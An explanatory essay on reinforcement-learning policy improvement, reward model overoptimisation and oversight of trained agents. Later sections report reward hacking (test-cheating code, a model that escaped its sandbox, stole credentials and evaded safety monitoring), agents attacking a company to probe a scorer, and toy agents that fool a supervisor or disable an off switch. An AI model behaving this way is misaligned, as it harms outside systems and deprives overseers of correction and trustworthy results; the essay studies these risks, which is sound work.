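With only a few simulations, AlphaZero's search can fail to improve the policy even if every estimate is exact. Suppose the network gives the three moves in a position probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The third move wins and is worth 1, and the others are worth 0, so the network's policy is worth 0.2.

A search with two simulations tries the first move and finds a value of 0. The first move's bonus then falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the search tries the second move, whose bonus is 0.3. The search then ends without trying the third. The visit counts give the three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and a network that imitates them perfectly will never win.

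Ivo Danihelka and colleagues solved this problem in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (2022). They built the solution into AlphaZero and into MuZero, a later program that plans with a learned model of the game, and called the second version Gumbel MuZero. It starts by giving each move the score

log P + g

where g is a random number drawn separately for each move from the Gumbel distribution. This distribution has a convenient property: the move with the highest score is an exact random sample from the policy. The search examines only the k moves with the highest scores, estimates their values q, and chooses the move with the highest

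log P + g + σ(q)

where σ is any increasing function.

To see why this can't make the policy worse, let a be the move with the highest score at the start and b the final choice. If they differ, b started with a score no higher than a's and overtook it when σ(q) was added, so q(b) is at least q(a). Since a is a sample from the old policy, the final choice is at least as good as the old policy on average. This holds no matter how few moves the search examines, as long as their values are correct.

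In the example with k = 2, the winning move is one of the two examined about 49% of the time. If σ is steep enough, the program nearly always chooses the winning move when it has examined it, so the success rate rises from 20% to nearly 49%.

The network then learns from a related target, the exponential-weight update that met Oren and colleagues' condition for convergence. The weights depend on σ(q), using estimated values for moves the search did not examine. In Danihelka and colleagues' experiments, the new programs matched the best earlier results on Go, chess and Atari games and did much better than earlier methods when the search was short.

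### Expert iteration and best-of-N

Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber developed the same pattern independently in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). They called it expert iteration, with the tree search as the expert and the network as its apprentice. In the board game Hex, the method trained a better network than REINFORCE did.

With language models, the "expert" is often the same model, given several attempts and a way to select the good ones. In STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022), a model writes out its reasoning for each question, and the training data include only reasoning that led to the correct answer. If the model fails, the researchers give it the correct answer and have it try to write reasoning that leads there. They fine-tune the original model on the collected reasoning, use the result to generate new reasoning, and repeat. ReST (Gulcehre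 et al., 2023) samples a large batch of outputs, keeps those that a reward model scores above a threshold, and fine-tunes on them. It then raises the threshold and fine-tunes again.

Best-of-N sampling keeps the best of N answers to each prompt. Suppose that each answer is correct with probability 0.2, independently of the others, and that a perfect checker picks the best of four. The result is wrong only if all four are wrong, so the success rate is

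1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59

The improvement theorem applies exactly here because the value of a whole answer is its reward, which a perfect checker measures without error. A network that imitated the selected answers perfectly would be right 59% of the time with a single answer. Another round of selection and imitation would raise this to 97%, the same as choosing the best of 16 answers from the original model. If a learned reward model replaces the checker, the selected answer may score highest without being the best.

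STaR and ReST discard an answer that fails the test, even if it was the best one. With a perfect checker, all the training data would be correct, and a model that imitated it perfectly would have a 100% success rate on any prompt it can ever solve. However, the data would contain few hard prompts. If the model attempts each prompt four times, it produces at least one correct answer 59% of the time when its success rate is 20%, but only 4% of the time when its success rate is 1%.

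### What imitation can lose

A model that guesses at random on multiple-choice questions with five options is right 20% of the time, and at least one of four guesses is right 59% of the time. But a model trained on the lucky guesses, with whatever reasoning came before them, would still be right only 20% of the time on new questions. The gain from selection carries over to new questions only if the selected answers have something in common that the network can learn.

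In tasks with many steps, small imitation errors add up. If the network departs from the improved policy in 1% of steps, it departs at least once in about a third of 40-step tasks. It may then reach a state that the improved policy never visited, so the training data do not show how to recover. AlphaGo Zero reduces this problem by generating new games with the current network, whereas a single round of imitation on a fixed dataset does not.

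Training only on successes also discards the information in failures, so the network never learns which plausible mistakes to avoid. GRPO, by contrast, directly lowers the probability of wrong answers.

### Choosing each action of an agent

A selection step can also be used without imitation. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, tested this on agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a terminal. At each turn, one language model (the generator) proposes N actions, and another (the selector) picks one. The agent executes only that action, so it doesn't need to undo anything or run copies of the environment.

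The selector doesn't have to be perfect. In any state s, let g(s) be the average amount by which the best of the N candidates beats v(s), the value of the generator's own policy. Let e(s) be the average amount by which the selector's choice falls short of the best candidate. Then, by the performance difference lemma,

J(with selector) − J(generator alone) = Σ N′(s) [g(s) − e(s)]

where N′(s) counts discounted visits to s by the agent with the selector. A selector that chose at random would have e = g and change nothing. So the condition for improvement is that the selector beats chance on average, in the states that the new agent reaches. This is weaker than the condition in the classical theorem, which has to hold in every state, and so is the conclusion, which concerns only the average return from the start.

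Bhandari and colleagues measured the results on the 89 tasks of the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark, with four attempts per task and two selectors. The table shows the share of attempts that passed, averaged over the selectors.

| Generator | No selector | N = 4 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | 47.5% | 52.8% | 55.2% |
| K2-Horizon, 375 billion parameters | 73.3% | 77.9% | 76.7% |

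The larger generator did slightly worse with eight candidates than with four, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The agents needed 40–50% fewer turns and repeated failed commands less often, but each attempt used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens.

Both selectors were stronger than the generators. One of them, Kimi-K3, passes about 88% of these tasks by itself in public tests with different agent software, more than any of the combinations. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model can improve by selecting among its own actions, which it would have to do in a self-training loop like AlphaGo Zero's.

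The selector caused a failure in a task that Qwen3.6 passed all four times without it. The agent had to merge data from three sources and label them "source_a", "source_b" and "source_c" in a report. In one turn, six of the eight candidates had the right labels, so a random choice would have had a 75% chance of using them. The selector instead picked a candidate that used "a", "b" and "c", because that candidate also ran its script immediately. The agent later checked the report against these wrong labels, and the selector accepted the submission because the check had passed.

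### A critic that explains its judgement

A selector can only choose among actions that the generator proposes. Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, use a critic to suggest new ones. Their method, NLAC, gives a single language model three roles:

1. As the critic, it predicts in a few sentences what will happen after an action, judges whether the action was the best available, and if not, explains how to improve it.
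2. As the refiner, it reads the criticism and proposes a better action.
3. As the policy, it learns to produce the refined action without seeing the criticism.

In one example from a customer-service test, an agent is about to change an order for a customer who wants several exchanges, but the rules allow only one change per order. The critic predicts that a second change will fail, so the refined action is to ask first whether the customer wants to change anything else.

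The critic learns similarly to Sarsa. After each real step, the model combines what happened with its prediction of what comes next, and the combined description becomes the training target for the earlier prediction. The critic can therefore learn from single steps, including old ones.

The table shows success rates for a 32-billion-parameter model. The fourth method also uses a language critic, but it samples several actions and imitates the one the critic rates highest.

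| Method | Hard maths | Twenty questions | Customer service, retail | Customer service, airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate successful attempts | 69.4% | 22.0% | 35% | 29% |
| PPO | 73.4% | 24.0% | 52% | 41% |
| GRPO | 71.8% | 25.6% | 49% | 39% |
| Imitate the highest-rated action | 71.2% | 31.4% | 51% | 36% |
| NLAC | 72.7% | 32.1% | 56% | 43% |

Imitating whole successful attempts did worst in every column. A successful conversation can contain bad actions, and this method imitates those too. NLAC did best on the three tasks with many turns, though it only narrowly beat the fourth method at twenty questions. PPO did slightly better than NLAC in maths, where the whole solution counts as one action and the critic has no later steps to predict.

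Hong and colleagues also present a proof that NLAC converges to an optimal policy. The proof assumes that the critic ranks actions correctly and that the refined action is never worse than the original, which they admit is a strong assumption. It also assumes that the trained network matches the refiner exactly, so it leaves out any loss from imitation.

Even with these assumptions, the proof doesn't guarantee improvement, because a refiner that returned every action unchanged would satisfy them. The last step is that steady improvement must reach an optimal policy in any finite MDP, but the halfway rule is a counterexample for stochastic policies, which include language models. The case for NLAC therefore depends on its experimental results.

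### Robots with frozen and trained policies

Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, compared methods that improve a robot's policy with and without changing it. They started with a large pretrained policy that could pick up various household objects in simulation about 30% of the time. It then practised on between 1 and 144 tasks with one of three methods:

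- **Imitation.** The policy learns to reproduce its own successful attempts, without a critic.
- **Selection.** The policy stays frozen. It proposes 32 actions at a time, and the robot carries out the one that a learned critic rates highest.
- **Training on the critic.** Small PPO-like steps change the policy so that the critic rates its actions more highly.

When the robot practised on many tasks, selection beat imitation by 15 to 21 percentage points on those tasks, and training on the critic beat imitation by 43 to 50 points. Training on the critic, the most successful method, is an ordinary actor-critic method and never builds a separate improved policy to imitate.

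After imitation on 64 tasks, the robot's success rate on objects it had not practised with was 10.6 points lower than before training. Both methods with a critic improved the overall success rate on these new objects, by up to 39 points, if the practice tasks were varied enough.

Wine bottles were an exception. After practice on 144 tasks, none of which involved a wine bottle, the frozen policy with selection picked them up 44% of the time, compared with 24% after practice on fewer tasks. The policy trained on the critic succeeded only 12% of the time, well below the original policy. Korniak and colleagues suggest that policy updates help with objects similar to those in training but can cause forgetting on others. A frozen policy can still propose everything it could before, so a bad choice by the critic affects only that attempt.

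## What happens when the policy moves beyond what the reward model can judge?

Every guarantee so far concerns the reward the algorithm measures. In RLHF, that reward is a network's prediction of human judgement, and the prediction is reliable only for answers similar to those people compared. Training can shift the policy towards answers that the network misjudges. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), optimising a fixed reward model almost always raises its score, but quality as people judge it rises only for a while and then often falls. Raising the score past that point is called overoptimisation.

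### How higher scores can come with worse answers

Suppose people usually preferred thorough answers to short ones, so the reward model learned to score longer answers higher. The reference policy also gives a few padded answers, whose useful content is hard to find.

| Kind of answer | Share under the reference policy | Reward model's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 0 | 0 |
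| Thorough | 9.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Padded | 0.1% | 2 | −1 |

The reward model correctly scores 99.9% of the reference policy's answers. A thousand comparisons of two answers each would include only about two padded answers, too few for the reward model to learn much about padding.

The optimal policy for the penalised reward multiplies each share by exp(score / β), where β is the penalty weight, then rescales the shares to sum to 1. The next table shows the result as β falls.

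| β | Average score | Average true quality | Padded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 3% |
| 0.25 | 1.22 | 0.26 | 32% |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | −0.99 | 99.5% |

At first, thorough answers mostly replace short ones, and both averages rise. With a weaker penalty, padded answers take over. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses answer length to illustrate this kind of failure, and reports seeing optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

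Value estimates failed in a similar way in Young and Sutton's examples, but a reward model's errors are harder to correct. If a critic overrates a state, the real rewards an agent receives after entering it usually lower the estimate. But the inflated score a reward model gives a padded answer is itself the reward, so nothing in training corrects it.

In another respect, the reward model's problem is easier. People's judgements of answers stay valid when the policy changes, unlike value estimates, so the reward model lacks only comparisons of the new kinds of answer.

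### The shape of the curve

Measuring overoptimisation with people would require a huge number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, instead. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-N sampling, and tracked the gold score.

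Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. If the initial policy has a gold score of zero, the gold score R follows these curves:

best-of-N: R = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Broadly, a sets how fast the score rises at first, and b sets how soon it turns down. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak, which is at d = a / 2b for best-of-N and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. The best-of-N curve returns to zero at twice the peak distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at 2.72 times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. (Gao and colleagues say that this second formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.)

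The best-of-N formula was chosen using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested up to N = 60,000. The KL divergence for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, so the test raised the maximum KL from 5.9 to 10 nats. The formula predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for it than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, while a hardly changed in reinforcement learning. Small changes in b can move the peak a lot because b appears inside an exponential. With a = 1, for example, reducing b from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from d = 10 to d = 20 and raises the highest gold score from 3.1 to 5. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

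Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found little sign that the larger one exploited the reward model more. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was about the same. Two sizes are weak evidence about much larger policies, and they warn that their curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model.

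Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be far too strict or too loose for the other.

DPO and similar methods train no separate reward model, but they overoptimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those in the dataset.

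### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. Then the expected quality of an answer with score x is

x × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. The score exaggerates the improvement, but a higher score still means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike the reward model's training data, such as the padded ones in the example.

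Even without a fall, a limited number of comparisons can support only a limited gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the qualities of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m such draws is on average about σ√(2 log m) above the mean when m is large. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and a KL divergence of K allows roughly a choice of the best among exp(K) answers. If every answer suits every prompt, the gain in true quality is at most

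σ √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2M))

The limit from the data is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by only 37%. Increasing the KL divergence beyond log(1 + 2M), where M is the number of comparisons, cannot raise it further. For 300,000 comparisons, that threshold is about 13. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the allowed KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

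They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 billion to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score grew roughly as √(log M). Log M fitted nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy when the comparisons were noisy, but M and √M fitted much worse. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so they don't show whether the same rule holds when PPO trains the policy.

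The theory also doesn't explain the fall. Its proof that a gain of this order is achievable uses an ideal proxy, which scores each answer at its expected quality given the comparisons. Optimising that proxy can't reduce true quality on average, but there is no such guarantee for a trained network scoring unfamiliar answers.

### What a KL penalty can't prevent

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked much like stopping training early, keeping the policy closer to its starting point. At any given KL divergence, the penalty left the gold score unchanged but raised the proxy score, which widened the gap between them. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

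Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Errors are heavy-tailed when the chance of one larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential exp(−cx) with c > 0, so enormous errors are rare but not extremely rare.

For example, suppose a policy behaves like the reference policy except that, with probability p = 10/t, it gives an answer that scores above t. This adds at least 10 to the average score, however large t is. If q is the reference policy's probability of giving such an answer, the KL divergence is about p log(p/q) when p is small. The table compares two possible distributions of scores under the reference policy.

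| t | KL divergence if q = 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL divergence if q = exp(−t) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy gets its extra 10 points while its KL divergence from the reference policy stays close to zero. In the last row, it gives the reference policy's usual answers 99.999% of the time, so its true quality barely changes if true quality is light-tailed. With the light tail, the log term grows as fast as p shrinks, so the KL divergence stays near 10.

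The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models for heavy tails. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one set of results for random text was ambiguous. They then searched for text with extreme scores. If a policy produced the highest-scoring text from this search 1% of the time, its average score would rise by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. The search covered a tiny part of all possible text, so it doesn't rule out heavy tails. Capping the reward would prevent the failure the theorem describes.

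Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty eventually raises true quality as far as we like. Without independence, light tails aren't enough to make optimisation safe, as their example shows. Quality follows a standard normal distribution. Answers with a quality between −1 and 1 have random errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have none. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet as we select for higher and higher scores, nearly all the answers we get have a quality of at most 1, because large errors are far more common than exceptional quality.

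Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimisation even though reward models look light-tailed. They also conclude that the KL penalty can't be the only reason RLHF has worked so far.

### Retraining the reward model

One remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. In the padding example, the policy trained with β = 0.25 pads 32% of its answers. A thousand new comparisons between pairs of its answers would include about 640 padded answers instead of two, and the reward model could learn from them that people dislike padding.

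This restores the cycle of evaluation and improvement on a slower timescale. The evaluation is still incomplete, because the reward model stays fixed during the thousands of policy updates in each round.

Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and the constants stay the same, the final gold score is higher than after a single round of length d by

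b d log k

In effect, this places k copies of the early part of the curve end to end. If each round stops at its peak, four rounds would bring four times the gain of one. The prediction assumes that every new reward model is as useful as the first and that the distances from each round add up.

In practice, the gains from repeated retraining shrink. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 70 million or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of people. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, with the policy restarted each time, the score stayed positive at that divergence. But most methods improved little after the third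 round, and some overoptimisation remained in all of them.

The best results came from training each reward model on all the comparisons so far, which is consistent with old judgements staying valid when the policy changes. Training on only the latest comparisons worked less well but still clearly beat a single round, even though each reward model then had no more data than the first one. So some of the benefit comes from judging the current policy's answers, and some from having more data.

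When the reward models were small, averaging the scores of models from different rounds brought no significant gain over using the latest one. With larger reward models, combining them worked much better and came close to the results from pooling all the comparisons.

The most reliable starting point for each round was the original reference policy. When each round continued from the previous policy instead, a policy that had overoptimised was hard to repair, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues suggest that the long training had left the policy with too little randomness. But their rounds ran well past the peak, so this result doesn't test Gao and colleagues' prediction for short rounds.

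The drawback of restarting is that, although the new reward model keeps what people have learned about bad answers, the policy has to learn everything else again.

Retraining cannot correct mistakes in human judgements. If people prefer padded answers because they look thorough, new comparisons will repeat the error. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball when it wasn't. Their experiments leave out this problem because the gold model is, by definition, always right. The same is true of the experiments by Wolf and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues, so they may understate how much quality is lost when real people provide the feedback.

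### Rewards from automatic checkers

Policies can also exploit gaps in an automatic checker. Suppose a task counts as solved if the code passes ten tests. A model then earns a reward of 1 whether it writes a general solution or code that recognises the ten inputs and prints the expected outputs.

Suppose that on a hard task, the reference policy solves the problem properly 1% of the time, cheats successfully 4% of the time and fails otherwise. The exponential formula multiplies the probabilities of proper solutions and cheats by the same factor. As failures disappear, proper solutions approach 20% and cheats approach 80%. The measured success rate rises from 5% to nearly 100%, while the true rate rises only from 1% to about 20%. If the task has no proper solution, every measured success is a cheat. Capping the reward doesn't help, because a cheat earns no more than a proper solution.

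To study the effects of such rewards, Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a large model, of the same class as Claude Opus, on 80 of Anthropic's own training environments that they knew were open to reward hacking (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, 2026). They consider this a plausible stand-in for a real training run in which developers made little effort to prevent reward hacking.

The model learned to cheat in training and then behaved worse in other settings. In simulated cybersecurity evaluations, it escaped its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. Its written reasoning focused strongly on satisfying the grader or scoring highly. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research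 or gain reward beyond the current task.

Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack in these evaluations, so the training changed its behaviour. This comparison alone can't separate the effect of flawed rewards from that of more reinforcement learning. That would take a second model trained for just as long on sound environments. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind recent cybersecurity incidents.

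In one of these incidents, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Many of the agents involved had tasks that were impossible by mistake, so they could pass only by deceiving or tampering with the scorer. The incident shows how the agents behaved in an evaluation, but it doesn't establish which training rewards led to that behavior.

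### A wrong reward or a policy that generalises badly?

A policy can also behave badly even when its reward is correct. Suppose a model learns to answer questions about documents, and a perfect judge rewards only correct answers. In every training document, the answer is in the first paragraph. A policy that reads only the first paragraph gets the highest possible return, so no improvement step would change it, but it fails on a document with the answer at the end.

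The judge would have given that failure a reward of zero, but it never scored one because training included no such document. The convergence theorems for a table of values avoid this problem by requiring updates in every state, but a neural network has to act in many states that did not appear in its training.

One way to tell the two problems apart is to score the bad behaviour with the training reward. A high score means the reward is wrong, and further training on it would reinforce the behaviour. A low score suggests the policy has generalised badly, and training on more varied tasks with the same reward may help.

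Wrong rewards and unwanted generalisation can occur together. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, the rewards were wrong because they favoured cheating on the training tasks. The attacks on outside systems came later, in new situations, so they also depended on how the model generalised. The same model appeared aligned in evaluations without a clear grader or a way to gain reward by misbehaving. One of the researchers comments that it is very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural evaluations that anything is wrong with the model.

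## Does the training algorithm affect what an overseer can see and correct?

If ordinary behaviour reveals so little about a policy, overseers need other ways to find and fix its faults. They can interrupt the agent, inspect the values it has learned, or supply part of the evaluation themselves. The training algorithm affects how well each of these works. A policy can learn to get around oversight when that oversight affects the rewards or values it trains on.

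### Interruptions can change what an agent learns

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) shows that interruptions can distort learning even when the reward is correct. In its example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time, it rains while the robot is outside, and a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. This lowers the expected reward for carrying a box to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors. In other settings, an agent might learn to disable the button that stops it.

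They treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy instead of a part of the environment. In states where a person may intervene, the agent's action probabilities become

θ × (interruption policy) + (1 − θ) × (the agent's own policy)

where θ is the chance that an interruption takes effect. A learning algorithm is safely interruptible if the agent's own policy still becomes optimal for the task without interruptions, even as θ rises to 1.

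Suppose a person interrupts the agent in the two-state example on half of its steps in B by forcing it to take "return". The table shows the action values that three algorithms learn for A.

| Algorithm | q(A, stay) | q(A, move) | Learned choice in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 17.2 | 18 | Move |
| Sarsa | 10 | 9 | Stay |
| Safe Sarsa | 17.2 | 18 | Move |

Q-learning reaches the same values with interruptions as without them. When the agent moves to B, the target for "move" is 0.9 times the highest estimate in B, whatever the person then forces the agent to do. An interruption affects which estimate gets the next update, but not the target of any update.

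Sarsa's target uses the action taken next. Half the time that action is a forced "return", so "move" looks worse, and the agent learns to stay in A, where nobody interrupts it. Orseau and Armstrong's fix, Safe Sarsa, draws the next action in the target from the agent's own policy, even if the person forced a different one.

The guarantees require a table of values, suitable step sizes, a finite MDP in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and a θ that stays below 1 during training. If the person always forced "return" in B, the agent would never try "stay" there and couldn't learn its value. Orseau and Armstrong let both the exploration rate and 1 − θ shrink like 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state. The chance of trying any given action then shrinks no faster than 1/n, which is slow enough that the agent never stops trying it.

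Safe interruptibility can reduce the reward an agent earns. As θ approaches 1, the Q-learning agent keeps moving to B and getting sent back, and earns almost nothing, while the Sarsa agent earns 1 at every step.

The agent also learns nothing about why the person objected. If the reward favours harmful behaviour, the agent will resume it when the interruptions stop, so someone still has to correct the reward. Orseau and Armstrong warn that discarding the interrupted episodes instead is also likely to bias learning. If people mostly interrupt trips that are going badly, for example, the remaining trips make the action look safer than it is.

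A strong learner can still be safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong prove a version of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run the agent itself. They leave open whether policy-search methods, which include policy gradients, can easily be made safely interruptible.

### Which algorithms learn to avoid oversight?

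Interruptions are one of several reasons why an agent's actions may differ from those its policy chose. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, cover them all with a modified-action MDP. This is an ordinary MDP plus a function

P(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that action a happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. The function can depend on the whole policy, so it can describe a supervisor who tests the policy before letting it act. It can also describe safety constraints, faulty motors or damage. *Discovering Agents* (2022) makes explicit that the agent sees the state when it chooses, but not the modification.

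In the main test, an agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the other one. It can then complete the task honestly or cheat by exploiting a flaw in the reward. The reward is 0 for honesty and 1 for cheating in simulation, and 2 for honesty and 3 for cheating in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the agent cheats there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3.

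Langlois and Everitt compared four algorithms. Virtual Sarsa has the same repair as Safe Sarsa, and Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually happened. The fourth, an evolution strategy, tries whole policies and shifts towards those with the highest total reward. The average rewards in the table follow from the rules above.

| Algorithm | Task it chooses | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in reality | Average reward |
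|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat, but the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Cheats | Tries to cheat, but the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task honestly | Cheats | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and was always honest would earn 1.8. Each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 of its training runs.

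The evolution strategy learned to behave well in the supervisor's test and cheat afterwards. Because it optimises only total reward, it can benefit from anything that weakens oversight, including a policy that merely looks safe. Empirical Sarsa takes account of modifications at later steps but not at the current one, so it learned to avoid the supervised task but not to fool the supervisor. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa earned the least reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably preferable because their cheating makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

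An algorithm that ignores modifications to the agent's actions also ignores harmful ones. In one grid world, the agent could press a button that disabled its off switch. In another, it could drink whisky, which earned a small reward but made most of its later actions random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch.

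Designers can sometimes get the right behaviour in both cases by choosing which action to record. If the training data contain the action the agent chose before the whisky changed it, Q-learning treats the random movement as part of the environment and learns to avoid it. This works only if the change depends only on the state and the policy's action probabilities in that state.

### What this means for large models

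Developers mostly train language models with policy gradients, and neither paper has a theorem for these methods. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE on a problem with one state and three actions, worth 1, 0 and −1, where the environment favoured whichever actions the policy made unlikely. REINFORCE came to choose the first two actions about equally often and earned −0.54 on average. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa earned −0.46, and the evolution strategy earned 0.55. Langlois and Everitt left the explanation of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work.

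REINFORCE weights each action by the return that actually followed, including any reward lost to later interruptions. For simple interruptions like those in the two-state example, this suggests it would tend to favour staying in A, as Sarsa does. GRPO and PPO with complete returns also use the rewards that followed, so they too could teach a policy to avoid interruptions, provided that interruptions occur in training and lower the reward.

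Even Q-learning loses its guarantee when a neural network replaces the table. Interruptions change how often the agent visits each state, and with shared parameters this can change the estimates in other states too.

A language model's pretraining text also includes material about off switches and supervisors, which it learns from before reinforcement learning starts. An algorithm that adds no incentive to resist interruption doesn't remove any tendency to resist that the model already has. The tabular results help identify the incentives a training method creates, but only tests on the large model can show how that model responds to them.

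### A critic's forecast is not the policy's goal

Actor-critic methods train a critic to forecast reward in each state. An overseer can inspect these forecasts and compare them with the reward the agent receives. A large error may mean that the agent has reached unfamiliar states. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) cautions that a critic may be unreliable for goals the agent has rarely explored or when the reward is far in the future, and suggests using disagreement between several critics to detect this.

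However, a good forecast of reward may not reveal what the policy pursues. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent with PPO on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

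They then examined the critic on 950 images of the game. Its forecasts were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no significant difference, so the critic had apparently learned to associate the wall with reward.

Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to test whether the policy was moving towards the states the critic rated highly. If it had been, the agent would have stopped at the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through every time, although the critic's forecast was highest just before it. The reward was for the coin, the critic gave the wall a high value, and the policy moved right. In training, all three led to the same behaviour, so nothing forced the policy and the critic to learn the same thing.

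An overseer could still have learned from the critic that something was wrong, because at the wall it predicted a reward that never came. But an overseer who used the critic to predict the agent's next move would have been wrong every time.

This result comes from one game, and the mismatch appeared in situations that were absent from the training of both the policy and the critic. The agent went for the coin much more often when training was slightly more varied, with the coin in a random place in just 2% of levels.

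Critics for language models can be uninformative even on familiar tasks. In Wang and colleagues' tests on maths problems, PPO's critic was no better than chance at identifying whether a step had helped. Even an accurate critic can't reveal a flawed reward. If code that prints the expected outputs passes every test, the critic correctly predicts a high reward for it.

### What remains when there is no critic

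GRPO and DPO don't learn to predict how well a partial answer will turn out, so an overseer has no stored estimate of where an answer started to go wrong. GRPO does produce sampled answers, their scores and the average score for each prompt, which an overseer can check. If the success rate on a prompt jumps from 2% to 95% within a few updates, someone should read the new answers to see whether the model has found a shortcut.

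An overseer can also estimate the missing values afterwards by sampling continuations, as VinePPO does during training. With 128 continuations and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points. That is precise enough to find a serious mistake, but sampling this many continuations at every token would take too much compute.

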